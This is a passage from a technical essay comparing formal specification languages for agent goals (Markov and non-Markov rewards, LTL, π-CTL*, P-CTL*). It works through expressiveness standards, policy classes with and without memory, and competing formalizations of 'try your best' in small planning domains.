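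No reward machine can produce this ordering. A finite machine in a finite environment has only finitely many rewards, so they all lie between −c and c for some c. After N steps, the remaining rewards can change the difference between J(π_q) and J(π₀) by at most 2cδᴺ/(1 − δ), which is tiny if N is large. For any fixed N, the probability that π_q leaves the room within N steps is at most Nq, so when q is small the two policies almost always earn the same rewards during those steps. J(π_q) must then approach J(π₀) as q approaches zero. But the task requires J(π_q) to be the same for every q > 0, so J(π₀) must also have that value and can't be higher. Markov rewards can't produce the ordering either, because a Markov reward is a reward machine with one state.

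A Markov reward can still make π₀, the policy of never leaving, the unique best policy. With a reward of 1 each time the agent stays and δ = 0.99, π₀ scores 100, while the policies with q = 0.001 and q = 0.01 score about 91 and 50. But the reward cannot rank all the inferior policies as equal, so this separation matters only to a designer who wants those ties.

### Optimal policies or whole rankings

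Subramani and colleagues compare formalisms by how they rank policies because training an agent to find an optimal policy is sometimes infeasible. In those cases, a specification that also ranks suboptimal policies correctly is more likely to give a useful training signal. They add that a ranking contains more information than a set of acceptable policies, so comparing rankings reveals every difference that comparing sets would. They note that decision theorists likewise ask which preference orderings a utility function can represent.

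The argument about training does not support every ordering that separates two formalisms. In the room example, the ordering that reward machines cannot produce gives a learner no reason to prefer leaving late to leaving early. The Markov reward does give one, and would probably be easier to learn from. If we asked only for a set of acceptable policies, two of the five failures in the table would disappear, because LTL can pick out the best of three deterministic policies and a reward machine can make staying in the room the only optimal policy.

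Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) use an even weaker standard in *Goals vs. Rewards*, which mainly studies how well people write goals and rewards but also compares what final-state goals and rewards can express. They count a specification as correct for a target course of action if that course is one of the optimal ones. A planner that looks for the shortest plan never takes an avoidable detour, whatever its final-state goal, whereas some reward function makes the detour optimal. Their proof uses a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. By Abel and colleagues' standard, this reward would not express the detour, because the unwanted policies score just as well. A penalty of 1 for each departure from the detour would meet that standard, provided the reward can depend on the whole state.

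One can also ask whether the inexpressible orderings are reasonable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person's preferences between lotteries can be represented by expected utility exactly when they satisfy certain axioms. One of these, independence, says that if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Suppose a designer wants some outcome to have a probability of at least one half and cares about nothing else. Outer nonlinear rewards can express this preference, but the preference violates independence. Subramani and colleagues accept that someone who finds the axioms convincing may see little benefit in going beyond functions from trajectories to numbers.

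The same-action task is harder for a defender of the reward hypothesis to dismiss. The task can be expressed by a function that gives 1 to trajectories that use the same action throughout and 0 to the rest, so it is compatible with maximising expected utility. It conflicts only with the further assumption that utility is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Subramani and colleagues report that Bowling and colleagues, along with two other groups, found additional axioms that justify Markov rewards, but only if the discount factor may vary between transitions. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether people's goals ought to satisfy those axioms, and on how much of the past the designer may include in the state.

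Subramani and colleagues limit their results to finite environments and memoryless policies (which they call "stationary") because common learning methods have the same limits. Q-learning, for example, is guaranteed to converge only when there are finitely many states and actions, and it produces memoryless policies.

### What the agent could do

π-CTL* is not one of the 17 formalisms, but it would have an unusual place in the diagram. It divides deterministic policies into two classes, so it can't put three in strict order. Yet A□Eπ◇p can separate policies that differ only in states the agent never visits, and just two of the 17 formalisms can do that. One assigns an arbitrary number to each policy, and the other writes down the ordering directly.

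Skalse and Abate's modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, come closer to Baral and Zhao's policy quantifiers. According to Subramani and colleagues, Skalse and Abate showed that Markov rewards cannot express some of these tasks. The requirement that a robot always be able to get to a charger is a modal task. P-CTL* expresses it as Aπ□EPAπ◇c, where c means that a charger is present.

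In a single known environment, a Markov reward can express this particular requirement. The designer can work out in advance which states are safe, meaning that some policy guarantees reaching a charger from there. If the robot starts in a safe state and receives a penalty of 1 for entering any unsafe state, policies that meet the requirement score 0 and all others score below 0. If someone took away the robot's key to a gate, the designer would have to work out the safe states again, whereas the P-CTL* formula would stay the same.

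Maximisation also quantifies over policies without any modal vocabulary, since a policy is optimal only if no available policy scores higher. This is enough to give the right answers for the two doors, which no π-CTL* formula can do. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when the door opens, each push works with probability one half, and δ = 0.9. Using the key scores 1, always pushing scores 1/(2 − δ), or about 0.91, and waiting scores 0. The best policy is to use the key if there is one and push if there isn't, as the goal G requires.

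But this reward does not express G in general. Suppose one policy is certain to open the door, but only at the twentieth step, while another opens it at the first step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never opens it. The first policy scores 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, and the second scores 0.5. An agent that maximises the reward will therefore choose the second policy, although G requires it to guarantee an open door whenever it can.

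## What a comparison holds fixed: the domain and the class of policies

A designer who uses rewards may need a different reward function in each environment. Subramani and colleagues do not count this as a weakness, because their definition allows a new specification every time. Baral and Zhao want a single formula that is right everywhere. Say that a formula is right in a domain if, from every initial state there, it accepts exactly the policies that meet the goal. The two standards are then:

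- One formula for all domains: some formula is right in every domain.
- One formula per domain: for every domain, some formula is right in it.

Every goal that meets the first standard also meets the second, but some goals meet only the second. One example is G, the goal of guaranteeing an open door where possible and otherwise keeping one reachable.

### The two doors, one at a time

At the shut door, Aπ◇p selects the right policies if the agent has a key (Φ₁), and Aπ□Eπ◇p selects them if the agent has no key (Φ₂). At an open door, both formulas and G accept every policy. So π-CTL* meets the per-domain standard here, although no single π-CTL* formula is right for both doors.

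The per-domain standard turns out to be very easy to meet. Take any finite domain in which each state has a proposition that is true there and nowhere else, and use the state's name for that proposition. Let π be a policy that meets the goal from s. For each state x that the agent may reach under π, write

Aπ□(x → (Eπ◯y₁ ∧ … ∧ Eπ◯yₖ ∧ Aπ◯(y₁ ∨ … ∨ yₖ)))

where y₁, …, yₖ are the states that may follow when the agent does π(x) in x. Joined with "and", these formulas accept exactly the policies that have the same paths from s as π. A finite domain with finitely many actions has finitely many memoryless policies, so we can join the results for all the acceptable ones with "or". Doing this for each initial state, and adding the condition "if the agent starts in s", gives one formula for the whole domain.

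If each domain can have its own formula, π-CTL* can express every goal that depends only on a policy's paths, including the strange corridor goal that no language could express with a single formula. These formulas may be useless in practice, though, because a domain with ten states and three actions in each already has 59,049 memoryless policies to sort.

The construction needs the labels. Suppose one building contains both doors, the agent has a key to only one of them, and no proposition tells them apart. The paths from the first shut door match the paths from the second, so an agent that always pushes satisfies the same π-CTL* formulas at both. Even for this single domain, π-CTL* has no formula for G that is right from both starting points. If k marks the door with the key, the designer can write

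(k → Aπ◇p) ∧ (¬k → Aπ□Eπ◇p)

but somebody has to decide where k is true, which means working out by hand what EPAπ◇p expresses.

Baral and Zhao seem to mix up the two standards at one point. In 2006 they compare five policies in a five-state domain much like the one from 2004, and claim that no π-CTL* formula accepts only the best one, π₁. Under π₁, the agent takes an action that guarantees p if chance puts it in s₂, and one that keeps p reachable if chance puts it in s₃. Three of the other policies use a worse action in s₂, in s₃ or in both, and the fourth heads straight for a dead end. The states differ in their propositions, so let x₂ be true only in s₂ and x₃ only in s₃. The formula

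Eπ◇p ∧ Aπ□(x₂ → Aπ◇p) ∧ Aπ□(x₃ → Aπ□Eπ◇p)

accepts π₁ and rejects the other four. Zhao repeats the claim in his dissertation, but concedes a page later that π-CTL* might have a formula for a similar selection in this domain. The claim is only plausible if the formula has to keep picking the best policy after someone changes the domain.

### Which standard suits which designer

The per-domain standard suits a designer who knows the environment and expects it to stay the same, such as an engineer programming a robot arm in a closed factory cell. She can work out what the goal requires there and choose a formula to match. If a π-CTL* formula captures her goal in that factory, it seems reasonable to say that π-CTL* can express the goal, even if the same formula would fail in another factory.

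Someone who writes one instruction for robots in thousands of homes needs the other standard, because he doesn't know which robots will have a key. A formula chosen for one home may also stop being right if the owner loses the key, whereas the P-CTL* formula for G still works.

For rewards, the choice of standard is partly forced, because a reward function for Φ₁ has an entry for using the key, which does not exist in Φ₂. The LTL formulas that Subramani and colleagues compare with rewards are also tied to one environment, because their propositions are that environment's individual transitions. A single specification for several environments would need a vocabulary that they share, with propositions such as "the door is open".

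Failing the per-domain standard is more serious than failing the standard that requires one formula for every domain. No Markov reward makes an agent take the same action in two states without also allowing different actions, even if the designer knows everything about that environment. π-CTL*'s failure on G, however, goes away once the designer knows which door the agent will face. Success under the every-domain standard counts for more, since a formula that is right in every domain is more useful than a separate formula for each.

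Logicians still use the stricter standard when they compare languages. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL, the logic for games, with operators that give agents actions or take actions away. In that paper, two formulas are equivalent only if they have the same truth value in every state of every model. One language is at least as expressive as another if it has an equivalent for each of the other's formulas.

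Their proof that the granting operator adds expressive power to ATL uses a pair of models, much like the two doors, and a formula that is true if the agent can make p false at the next step after being given an action β. The first model has only one state, where p is true, and the agent already has β, so the formula is false. In the second model, β would lead from a state where p is true to one where it is false, but the agent doesn't have β, so the formula is true. The truth of an ATL formula depends only on what agents can do with the actions they have. In both models this agent can only stay where p is true, so every ATL formula has the same truth value in both.

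If we could choose an ATL formula for each model separately, the difference would disappear. A contradiction would work for the first model. In the second, p is true in only one of the two states, so some combination of p and ¬p is true in exactly the right states.

Galimullin and colleagues do work model by model, but for a different purpose. An older method forbids actions by listing the states where an agent may not use them. Their operators pick out states by conditions instead and are "not tailored for a specific model", so they cannot always reproduce such a list. Galimullin and colleagues therefore give each state of a finite model its own proposition, as in the construction for π-CTL* above.

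### A robot that has to remember

Comparisons can also disagree about which policies the agent may use. Zhao has a domain of four states in which this matters. His version is a bare diagram, but we can picture it as a building where a robot collects a parcel from the mail room and then leaves:

- In the hall (s₁), action a₁ takes the robot to the mail room and a₄ takes it to the exit.
- In the mail room (s₂), where p is true, a₂ takes it back to the hall or into a side passage, and chance decides which.
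- In the side passage (s₃), a₃ takes it to the hall.
- At the exit (s₄), where q is true, it can only stay.

The robot can also wait in any state. It starts in the hall and should visit the mail room and later reach the exit, which we can write as

R = Aπ◇(p ∧ ◇q)

No memoryless policy satisfies R, because such a policy always takes the same action in the hall. If that action is a₁, the robot goes back to the mail room whenever it returns to the hall, and it never leaves. If the action is a₄, the robot leaves without visiting the mail room. If the action is to wait, the robot neither visits the mail room nor leaves. A fixed list of actions doesn't work either, because after the mail room the robot may need a₄ or a₃, depending on where it ends up.

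A history-dependent policy solves the problem. The robot takes a₁ the first time it is in the hall and a₄ when it comes back. (In an appendix, Zhao gives a₃ for the last step, but the main text has a₄, and a₃ is not available in the hall.) Under this policy, the robot can follow two kinds of path, one straight back through the hall and one through the side passage, and both end at the exit with the parcel collected.

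A memoryless robot can come close to succeeding every time if it chooses at random. Suppose that, whenever it is in the hall, it takes a₄ with probability ε and a₁ otherwise. If ε is above zero, it is sure to leave eventually, and it misses the parcel only if it picks a₄ the first time. So it succeeds with probability 1 − ε. A smaller positive ε is always better, but at ε = 0 the robot never leaves and so never succeeds. Subramani and colleagues rank memoryless policies that can choose at random. In their version of LTL, the formula ◇(p ∧ ◇q) would therefore produce a ranking with no best policy, although a robot with memory could succeed every time.

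We could also put the memory into the state. If each state records whether the robot has been to the mail room, the hall becomes two states, "before" and "after". A memoryless policy can then take a₁ in the first and a₄ in the second. But before describing the domain, the designer has to know what the robot will need to remember, and another goal might require a different record.

### When the verdict on an old policy changes

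π-CTL* and P-CTL* both have versions that allow history-dependent policies. Zhao doesn't spell out what a nested operator does with the past. The natural reading is that the agent keeps its whole history when the operator looks ahead from a later state.

In P-CTL*, the wider class changes the truth value of some formulas for policies the agent already had. Zhao's example is

Aπ□¬EP R

which requires that, in every state the agent may reach, no policy is certain to achieve R. Consider a robot that waits in the hall for ever. If EP covers only memoryless policies, nothing guarantees R from the hall, so the formula is true. If EP also covers history-dependent policies, one of them does guarantee R, so the formula is false. The robot does the same thing in both cases.

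Few people would give a robot that formula as a goal. The same thing happens with an ordinary instruction, though: "If you can be sure of collecting the parcel and then leaving, do that. Otherwise just leave." As a formula, this is

(EP R → R) ∧ (¬EP R → Aπ◇q)

A robot that goes straight to the exit satisfies the parcel goal if the policy class contains only memoryless policies, but violates it if the class also contains history-dependent ones.

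| Formula | What the robot does in the hall | EP covers memoryless policies | EP also covers history-dependent policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aπ□¬EP R | waits for ever | true | false |
| Parcel goal | leaves at once | true | false |
| Aπ◇q | leaves at once | true | true |

The conservative comparison requires that each old formula be satisfied by the same old policies as before. P-CTL* with history-dependent policies is therefore not above ordinary P-CTL*, even though it has the same formulas and more policies. Baral and Zhao state this without proof as the last item of Proposition 3 in their 2006 paper.

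Proposition 36 of the dissertation also shows that pairing each old policy with a different new one would not help. With history-dependent policies, nothing the robot does from the hall satisfies Aπ□¬EP R, because the requirement already fails in the hall. Ordinary P-CTL* is not above the history-dependent version either, since no memoryless policy satisfies R. Zhao calls the result "mildly surprising".

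It matters less for the goals that he and Baral proposed. Their formula for G contains the condition EPAπ◇p, and memory makes no difference to whether some policy guarantees p. If each action has finitely many possible results, a history-dependent policy that guarantees p from some state must reach p within a limited number of steps. Each such state therefore has a smallest limit that any policy can achieve from it, and some action there leads only to states with smaller limits. A memoryless policy that always picks such an action must reach p. So if the robot's own policy is memoryless, it satisfies the formula for G either in both languages or in neither. Similar arguments cover all the conditions that follow EP in the 2006 examples, including maintaining p and keeping p reachable.

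A language could also restore the conservative relation by keeping EP for memoryless policies and adding a second quantifier for history-dependent ones. Baral and Zhao did the same kind of thing when they introduced Eπ for the policy's paths and kept E for the domain's paths. Every old formula would then keep its truth value for every old policy, and users could choose which class of policies they meant.

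### π-CTL* passes one comparison and fails another

Without EP, widening the class of policies does not cause this problem, because the truth of a π-CTL* formula never depends on other policies. A memoryless policy satisfies the same formulas whether or not the language also allows policies with memory. The version of π-CTL* with history-dependent policies is therefore more expressive in the conservative sense, as Baral and Zhao say in item 5 of Proposition 3. By Proposition 35 of the dissertation, the relation does not hold in reverse, because only a history-dependent policy satisfies R in the building.

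Treating goals as functions gives a different answer. Zhao returns to the door with the key and asks which path sets belong to policies that satisfy Aπ◇p there. For memoryless policies, he lists the path sets for using the key and for always pushing. Including the second is a mistake because, as he says nine pages earlier, always pushing doesn't guarantee an open door, so the correct value is {Key}.

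His point still holds after the correction. With history-dependent policies, an agent can push or wait for any finite number of steps before it uses the key, and the door is still guaranteed to open. (He describes a policy that pushes twice first, but the path set he gives fits one push.) Each such policy has a finite set of steps at which the door may first open, and every non-empty finite set of steps is possible. So the value of Aπ◇p at the shut door grows from one path set to infinitely many, and the formula denotes a different function.

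Zhao concludes only that Aπ◇p no longer expresses the old function. Another formula might still express it. At this door, for example, Aπ◯p has the value {Key} for both classes of policies, though it would give the wrong value wherever p is two steps away.

The robot's building shows that no formula of the history-dependent language names, in general, the function that Aπ◇q names for memoryless policies. Consider the original building and a version whose states record a visit to the mail room, where both halls have the same propositions. Each history in one building corresponds to exactly one history in the other, so every history-dependent policy has a counterpart that satisfies the same formulas. The policy of fetching the parcel and then leaving guarantees q, but it needs memory in the original building. The function for memoryless policies therefore includes this policy's path set only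 in the building with the record. A formula of the history-dependent language would have to include it in both buildings or in neither, so it cannot name that function.

Zhao also claims that P-CTL* with history-dependent policies has no formula that means what Aπ□¬EP R means in ordinary P-CTL*. Zhao's proof shows only that this formula changes its meaning between the two languages, but the same pair of buildings supports the full claim. Under the ordinary meaning, waiting in the hall is acceptable in the original building and unacceptable in the one with the record, while every formula of the new language accepts waiting in both buildings or in neither.

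So the conservative comparison ranks the history-dependent version of π-CTL* above the ordinary one, while comparing functions ranks neither above the other. The conservative answer seems closer to what users care about. Someone who asks for a guaranteed open door still wants the same thing when the agent becomes able to push twice before using the key. The function changes because its value lists only what the agent's policies can produce, so it depends on the agent's abilities as well as the requirement.

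We could separate the goal from the class of policies by letting the goal include every set of paths on which the door always opens, whether or not any policy produces that set. A formula would then express the goal if it accepted exactly those sets in the goal that the agent's policies can produce. On this definition, Aπ◇p expresses the same goal for both classes. The parcel goal doesn't fit the definition, because what it requires depends on which policies are available.

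The orderings of Subramani and colleagues are more like π-CTL*, in that a policy's score or rank in all 17 formalisms doesn't depend on which other policies the agent could have used. If one formalism could match another's rankings over a wider class of policies, it could also match them over the memoryless ones. Their results that one formalism can't express everything another can would therefore still hold for a wider class, but some of their results that one can might not.

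### Making the class of policies part of the goal

Zhao's Definition 26 handles the parcel goal by adding a third argument. A goal becomes a function g(s, Φ, 𝒫), where 𝒫 is the agent's policy structure, the class of policies it can follow. A formula φ expresses the goal if φ(s, Φ, 𝒫) = g(s, Φ, 𝒫) for every state, domain and class. Zhao adds 𝒫 because users may know what they want without knowing how the agent works. They can give every robot the same formula, and each robot interprets it according to its abilities.

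On this definition, one function can require a robot without memory to leave at once and a robot with memory to fetch the parcel first. P-CTL* and its history-dependent version become one language with two values of 𝒫, so the change in the parcel goal's verdict is no longer a conflict between two languages.

The definition also gives P-CTL* an advantage that it lacked when the designer knew the domain. Suppose she knows every detail of the building but not whether the robot has memory. Going straight to the exit is right for a robot without memory and wrong for one with it. The building, the policy and its path are the same in both cases, so every π-CTL* formula has the same truth value in both, and she needs a quantifier over policies to distinguish them.

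These advantages come with drawbacks. We can no longer ask whether richer policies make a language more expressive, since the language covers all classes at once. A formula is also easier to get wrong, because it must match the goal even for classes that the designer may never use. And knowing the formula and the building is not enough to predict or check what a robot should do.

Allowing history-dependent policies also makes checking harder. A program can evaluate EP R over the building's 12 memoryless policies by trying each one, but there are infinitely many history-dependent policies, so it needs a method that covers them without trying each individually.

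Most of the extra work falls to whoever turns the user's sentence into a function, because g needs a value for every class. The condition "if you can be sure of collecting the parcel" is clear enough for a robot that has memory and for one that never will have it, but less clear for a robot that would have enough memory after a software update.

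## Competing readings of "try your best"

"Try your best to reach p" is another instruction that can be formalized in different ways. Baral and Zhao discuss it often, and their work contains two formulas for it. In the five-state domain of their 2006 paper, one formula accepts a single policy from the initial state and the other accepts none.

### Five policies in one domain

The agent starts in s₁, and p is true only in s₄. It can wait in any state, and it also has six other actions:

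- In s₁, a₁ leads to s₂, s₃ or s₅, and a₆ leads to s₅.
- In s₂, a₂ leads to s₄, and a₅ leads to s₄ or back to s₂.
- In s₃, a₃ leads to s₄ or back to s₃, and a₄ leads to s₄ or s₅.

In s₄ and s₅ the agent can only wait, so s₅ is a dead end. Without the risk that a₁ leads to s₅, an agent could take a₁, then a₂ or a₃, and keep p reachable throughout. Zhao says that no policy can keep p reachable throughout from s₁.

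Baral and Zhao compare five policies. Four of them start with a₁ and differ in what the agent does in s₂ and s₃, and π₅ takes a₆. They judge the actions state by state. In s₁, a₁ is better than a₆ because a₆ makes p impossible. In s₂, a₂ is better than a₅ because it guarantees p. In s₃, a₃ is better than a₄ because the agent can always try again. They therefore rank π₁ first, since it uses the better action in every state. Next are π₂ and π₃, which they don't rank against each other because each uses the better action in only one of s₂ and s₃. Then comes π₄, which uses the worse action in both, and π₅ is last.

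### Three conditionals

To pick out π₁, Baral and Zhao write one conditional for each grade of policy:

- Weak: Aπ□(EPEπ◇p → Eπ◇p)
- Strong cyclic: Aπ□(EPAπ□Eπ◇p → Aπ□Eπ◇p)
- Strong: Aπ□(EPAπ◇p → Aπ◇p)

Each conditional applies in every state the agent may reach. If some policy is weak from such a state, the agent's policy must also be weak from that state. The same rule applies to the other two grades.

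The conditionals' requirements therefore depend on the best grade of policy available in each state. From s₁ the agent can only have a weak policy, because a₁ may lead to s₅. From s₂ it can have a strong one, by taking a₂. From s₃ it can have a strong cyclic policy but not a strong one, because a₃ may fail every time. In s₄ it already has p, and in s₅ no policy of any grade exists, so the conditionals require nothing there.

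| Policy | Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Action in s₃ | Weak | Strong cyclic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | passes | passes | passes |
| π₂ | a₁ | a₂ | a₄ | passes | fails | passes |
| π₃ | a₁ | a₅ | a₃ | passes | passes | fails |
| π₄ | a₁ | a₅ | a₄ | passes | fails | fails |
| π₅ | a₆ | wait | wait | fails | passes | passes |

These results match those Baral and Zhao report. The failures of π₂, π₃ and π₄ come from the worse actions in s₂ and s₃. Although π₅ is the worst policy, it passes two of the three conditionals because the agent goes from s₁ to s₅ and never visits a state where a strong or strong cyclic policy is available. It fails only the weak conditional, in s₁, where the agent had a chance of reaching p and gave it up.

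Of the domain's 27 memoryless policies (three choices in each of s₁, s₂ and s₃), only π₁ passes all three conditionals. A user with a more relaxed idea of trying can drop a conditional. For example, the weak and strong conditionals together accept π₁ and π₂, so they suit someone who insists on a guarantee when there is one but doesn't mind a gamble in s₃. A user can accept any subset of the five policies by combining the conditionals with "and", "or" and "not".

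The weak conditional does not need a quantifier over policies. Its condition, EPEπ◇p, is equivalent to E◇p in every domain, although Baral and Zhao say that π-CTL* cannot express it. If some policy may reach p, the domain has a path to p. Conversely, if the domain has a path to p, a shortest one never visits a state twice, so a memoryless policy can follow it. The two versions of the conditional therefore accept the same policies in every domain. Zhao notices that they accept the same four policies here, but calls this "a rarity".

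The 2006 paper presents the conjunction of the three conditionals as a formal specification of trying one's best. Zhao's dissertation more cautiously calls it "one formal specification". Under any reading of "try", an agent should always be able to comply. This specification meets that requirement in finite domains, where some policy satisfies all three conditionals from every state. Under this policy, the agent stops once it has p. Where it can guarantee p, it takes an action that reduces the number of steps it may need. Where it can only keep p reachable, it takes an action that may bring it nearer to p and never leads to a state where it could no longer keep p reachable. Where it can't keep p reachable, it takes any action that may bring it nearer.

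However, the conjunction has only three grades, and it treats policies within a grade as equal. Suppose the agent had another action b in s₁ that leads to s₃ or s₅. An agent that takes b and then a₃ satisfies all three conditionals, as π₁ does, even though it has given up any chance of reaching s₂, where it could guarantee p. Whether b is worse than a₁ depends on how likely each action is to lead to s₅, and the domain doesn't specify those probabilities.

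### A second formula from the same authors

The other formula expresses G, the goal of guaranteeing p where possible and otherwise keeping it reachable. Zhao introduces the two-door example with an agent that "wants to try its best" to get to the state where p is true, so G is also meant as a reading of "try your best".

G and the three conditionals accept exactly the same policies at the two doors, and also in the five-state domain if the agent starts in s₂, s₃ or s₄. They differ from s₁. No policy guarantees p from there, so G requires the agent to keep p reachable at every point, which is impossible. Taking a₁ may lead to the dead end s₅, taking a₆ certainly will, and an agent that waits in s₁ forever never reaches p. G therefore rejects all 27 policies, including π₁, and gives the agent no reason to prefer π₁ to going straight to s₅.

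They also differ when the agent starts in s₅. The three conditionals accept any behavior, and G accepts none. Zhao's comments support the conditionals here. He writes that an agent may not have to do anything if it can convince the user that it cannot reach p, and that the user would still think it had tried its best.

G does not express the goal of holding back when the risk is too high, because waiting in s₁ is also unacceptable under G. In G's defense, a planner would report that no acceptable policy exists. This might prompt the user to give new instructions, which would be useful before a risky operation.

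A natural repair is to add a case to G requiring that an agent that can neither guarantee p nor keep it reachable throughout at least have a chance of reaching it. Baral and Zhao describe their conjunction this way, as a chain of "if" and "else-if", but the chain and the conjunction are different goals when the agent can leave p after reaching it. Suppose the agent could also move from s₄ to s₅, and its policy takes it from s₂ to s₄ and then to s₅. This policy satisfies the chain, because the agent could guarantee p from s₂ and the policy did so. It doesn't satisfy the conjunction, because the agent could also have kept p reachable for ever and didn't.

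### Trying as a built-in operator

Dal Lago, Pistore and Traverso took another approach in 2002 and made trying a basic operator of their language. As Baral and Zhao describe it in their 2004 paper, the language has four operators for simple goals: DoReach p and TryReach p for reaching a condition, and DoMaint p and TryMaint p for maintaining one. Users combine these goals with And, Then, Fail and Repeat. The semantics divides a policy's finite paths into successes and failures, and the policy satisfies a goal if none of those paths are failures.

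Baral and Zhao translate the four operators into π-CTL*:

| Operator | Formula in π-CTL* |
|---|---|
| DoReach p | Aπ◇p |
| TryReach p | Aπ□Eπ◇p |
| DoMaint p | Aπ□p |
| TryMaint p | Aπ□p |

TryReach is therefore the strong cyclic formula, which gives a third reading of "try your best", so it accepts pushing at the shut door even if the agent has a key. In the five-state domain, it accepts no policy from s₁, for the same reason that G accepts none.

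The operator Fail might help with dead ends. Under the goal g₁ Fail g₂, the agent pursues g₁ and turns to g₂ once g₁ is clearly out of reach. Baral and Zhao reply that people could mean several things by this, and that the operator can match only one of them. They also give variants of the reaching goals that they doubt the language can express. For instance, if p has to stay true after the agent reaches it, DoReach would become Aπ◇□p.

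Their sharpest complaint is about maintenance. TryMaint and DoMaint have the same translation, so the same policies satisfy both, and Baral and Zhao find this "somewhat unintuitive". They propose a different account of trying to maintain p, which is that in every state the agent may reach, its policy has some path on which p is true all the way:

Aπ□Eπ□p

But this formula is equivalent to Aπ□p, so it has the same fault they complain about. If p is always true on a path, it is true in the path's first state. So if every state the agent may reach is the start of such a path, p must be true in all of those states, which is what Aπ□p requires. Conversely, if p is true in every state the agent may reach, then p is always true on every path of the policy from those states.

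The attempt to copy TryReach fails because an agent can try again after failing to reach p, but once it lets p lapse, it has failed to maintain p. Baral and Zhao also mention the weaker formula Eπ□p, which requires only that the agent have some chance at the start of maintaining p for ever. This formula does differ from Aπ□p, but it is easy to satisfy.

Baral and Zhao add that DoMaint and TryMaint are no longer interchangeable inside a goal with Fail, because a policy can satisfy DoMaint p Fail q without satisfying TryMaint p Fail q. They count this against the language, since two goals satisfied by the same policies ought to be interchangeable inside larger goals too. A defender could answer that the operators differ in when the agent should give up, which matters only if it has another goal to pursue.

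### Degrees between "some path" and "every path"

Weak and strong policies are two extremes, with strong cyclic policies between them. In *The Planning Spectrum*, Pistore and Vardi (2007) asked how many other degrees there are for any LTL goal.

They imagine a game played after the agent has fixed its policy. Two players take turns to decide how the agent's actions turn out. Player A is hostile and wants the LTL formula to be false, and player E is friendly and wants it to be true. In each turn, a player controls the results of finitely many actions, and whoever has the last turn controls all the rest. A string of letters before the formula gives the order of the turns:

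- A.◇p means that the policy reaches p even if the hostile player decides everything, so the policy is strong.
- E.◇p means that the policy reaches p if the friendly player decides everything, so the policy is weak.
- AE.◇p means that the friendly player can still bring about p after any finite run of bad luck, so the policy is strong cyclic.

Pistore and Vardi prove that only eight of the infinitely many possible turn orders differ in strength. Two turns in a row by the same player are no better than one, and AEAE is equivalent to AE. This leaves A, E, AE, EA, AEA, EAE, and two games in which the players alternate forever, one starting with each player.

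For the goal of reaching p, the eight orders reduce to the three above. Once the friendly player has a turn, it can go straight to p if p is still reachable, and nothing later can undo this. Here, unlike in π-CTL*, every strong policy is also strong cyclic.

Maintaining p has three degrees too, but the middle one is EA instead of AE. It requires that some lucky beginning exists after which p is safe whatever happens, with p true during the beginning as well. A robot carrying a full tray over a rough floor might have such a policy if it can't spill anything once it gets to the smooth part. In π-CTL* one can write this as

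Eπ(p U Aπ□p)

This formula is weaker than Aπ□p and stronger than Eπ□p, so it is the kind of middle grade Baral and Zhao were looking for.

More complicated goals separate more of the degrees. In one of Pistore and Vardi's examples, a robot builds a tower of three blocks. Placing a block may bring the tower down, and somebody may bump the table while the robot waits. The goal is for the tower to stand infinitely often. A robot that rebuilds the tower whenever it falls meets this goal if the friendly player keeps getting turns, but if the hostile player has the last turn, it can knock the tower down every time.

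None of this singles out π₁. In the five-state domain, E.◇p accepts π₁, π₂, π₃ and π₄ from s₁, while AE.◇p and A.◇p accept nothing. Each degree depends only on the possible outcomes of the policy's own actions, so a better action that the agent passed over has no effect on it. A degree also applies to the policy as a whole, whereas Baral and Zhao's conditionals require a strong policy in s₂ and a strong cyclic one in s₃. Pistore and Vardi regard this inability to combine requirements of different strengths as their logic's greatest limitation compared with CTL*.

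### Ten steps in s₃

None of the readings so far uses probabilities or a deadline, but either could reverse the preference for a₃ over a₄. Suppose the agent has reached s₃ by chance, where a₃ succeeds with probability 0.001 on each attempt, and a₄ succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise leads to the dead end.

G, TryReach and the three conditionals all require a₃, because with a₃ the agent can always try again. This is a good choice if the agent has unlimited time. The probability that a₃ fails n times in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the agent is practically certain to succeed eventually, after 1,000 attempts on average. With a₄, it has a 1% chance of failing permanently.

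Now suppose that the agent has only ten steps. Its chance of success with a₃ is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about 1%, compared with 99% for a₄. Repeating a₃ becomes the better choice only if the agent has at least 4,603 steps. The difference also affects the choice of policy at the start. If a₁ is equally likely to lead to s₂, s₃ and s₅, and the agent has ten more steps after that, π₁ succeeds about 34% of the time and π₂ about 66%. So the policy that Baral and Zhao rank highest does much worse than one they rank below it.

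An agent that can count its steps does slightly better than either. It can try a₃ nine times and use a₄ on the last step, which succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.01, or about 99.01%. No memoryless policy can do this unless the state includes a clock. This policy does not satisfy the strong cyclic formula because its last step may lead to s₅.

Often there is no fixed deadline, but something may interrupt the agent. Suppose that after each step there is the same small chance that the agent has to stop. Even though a₃ is the action to choose according to logic, repeating it then beats a₄ only if this chance is below about 1 in 99,000.

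The user could write the deadline into the formula. In π-CTL*, a disjunction of p, ◯p, ◯◯p and so on, up to ten steps, expresses that p becomes true in time. Both actions make this possible and neither guarantees it, so the weak and strong grades treat a₃ and a₄ alike. Adding a clock to the state has the same effect on the three conditionals. When time runs out, every state without p is a dead end, so no policy can keep p reachable throughout, and an agent only has to preserve some chance of reaching p while one remains. The logical readings then no longer recommend the 1% option over the 99% one, but they still can't recommend the reverse, because Φ contains no probabilities.

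### What more context could settle

The readings differ in their assumptions about time, luck and dead ends. Under the last reading in the table, the agent should maximise its probability of reaching p within n steps.

| Reading | Deadline | An endless run of failures | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three conditionals | none | possible, so a guarantee is better than repeated attempts | the agent may risk one if it can't keep p reachable throughout |
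| G | none | possible, so a guarantee is better than repeated attempts | no policy that may lead to one is acceptable |
| TryReach | none | possible but excusable | no policy that may lead to one is acceptable |
| Highest probability | n steps | depends on the probabilities | a risk to weigh against the chance of success |

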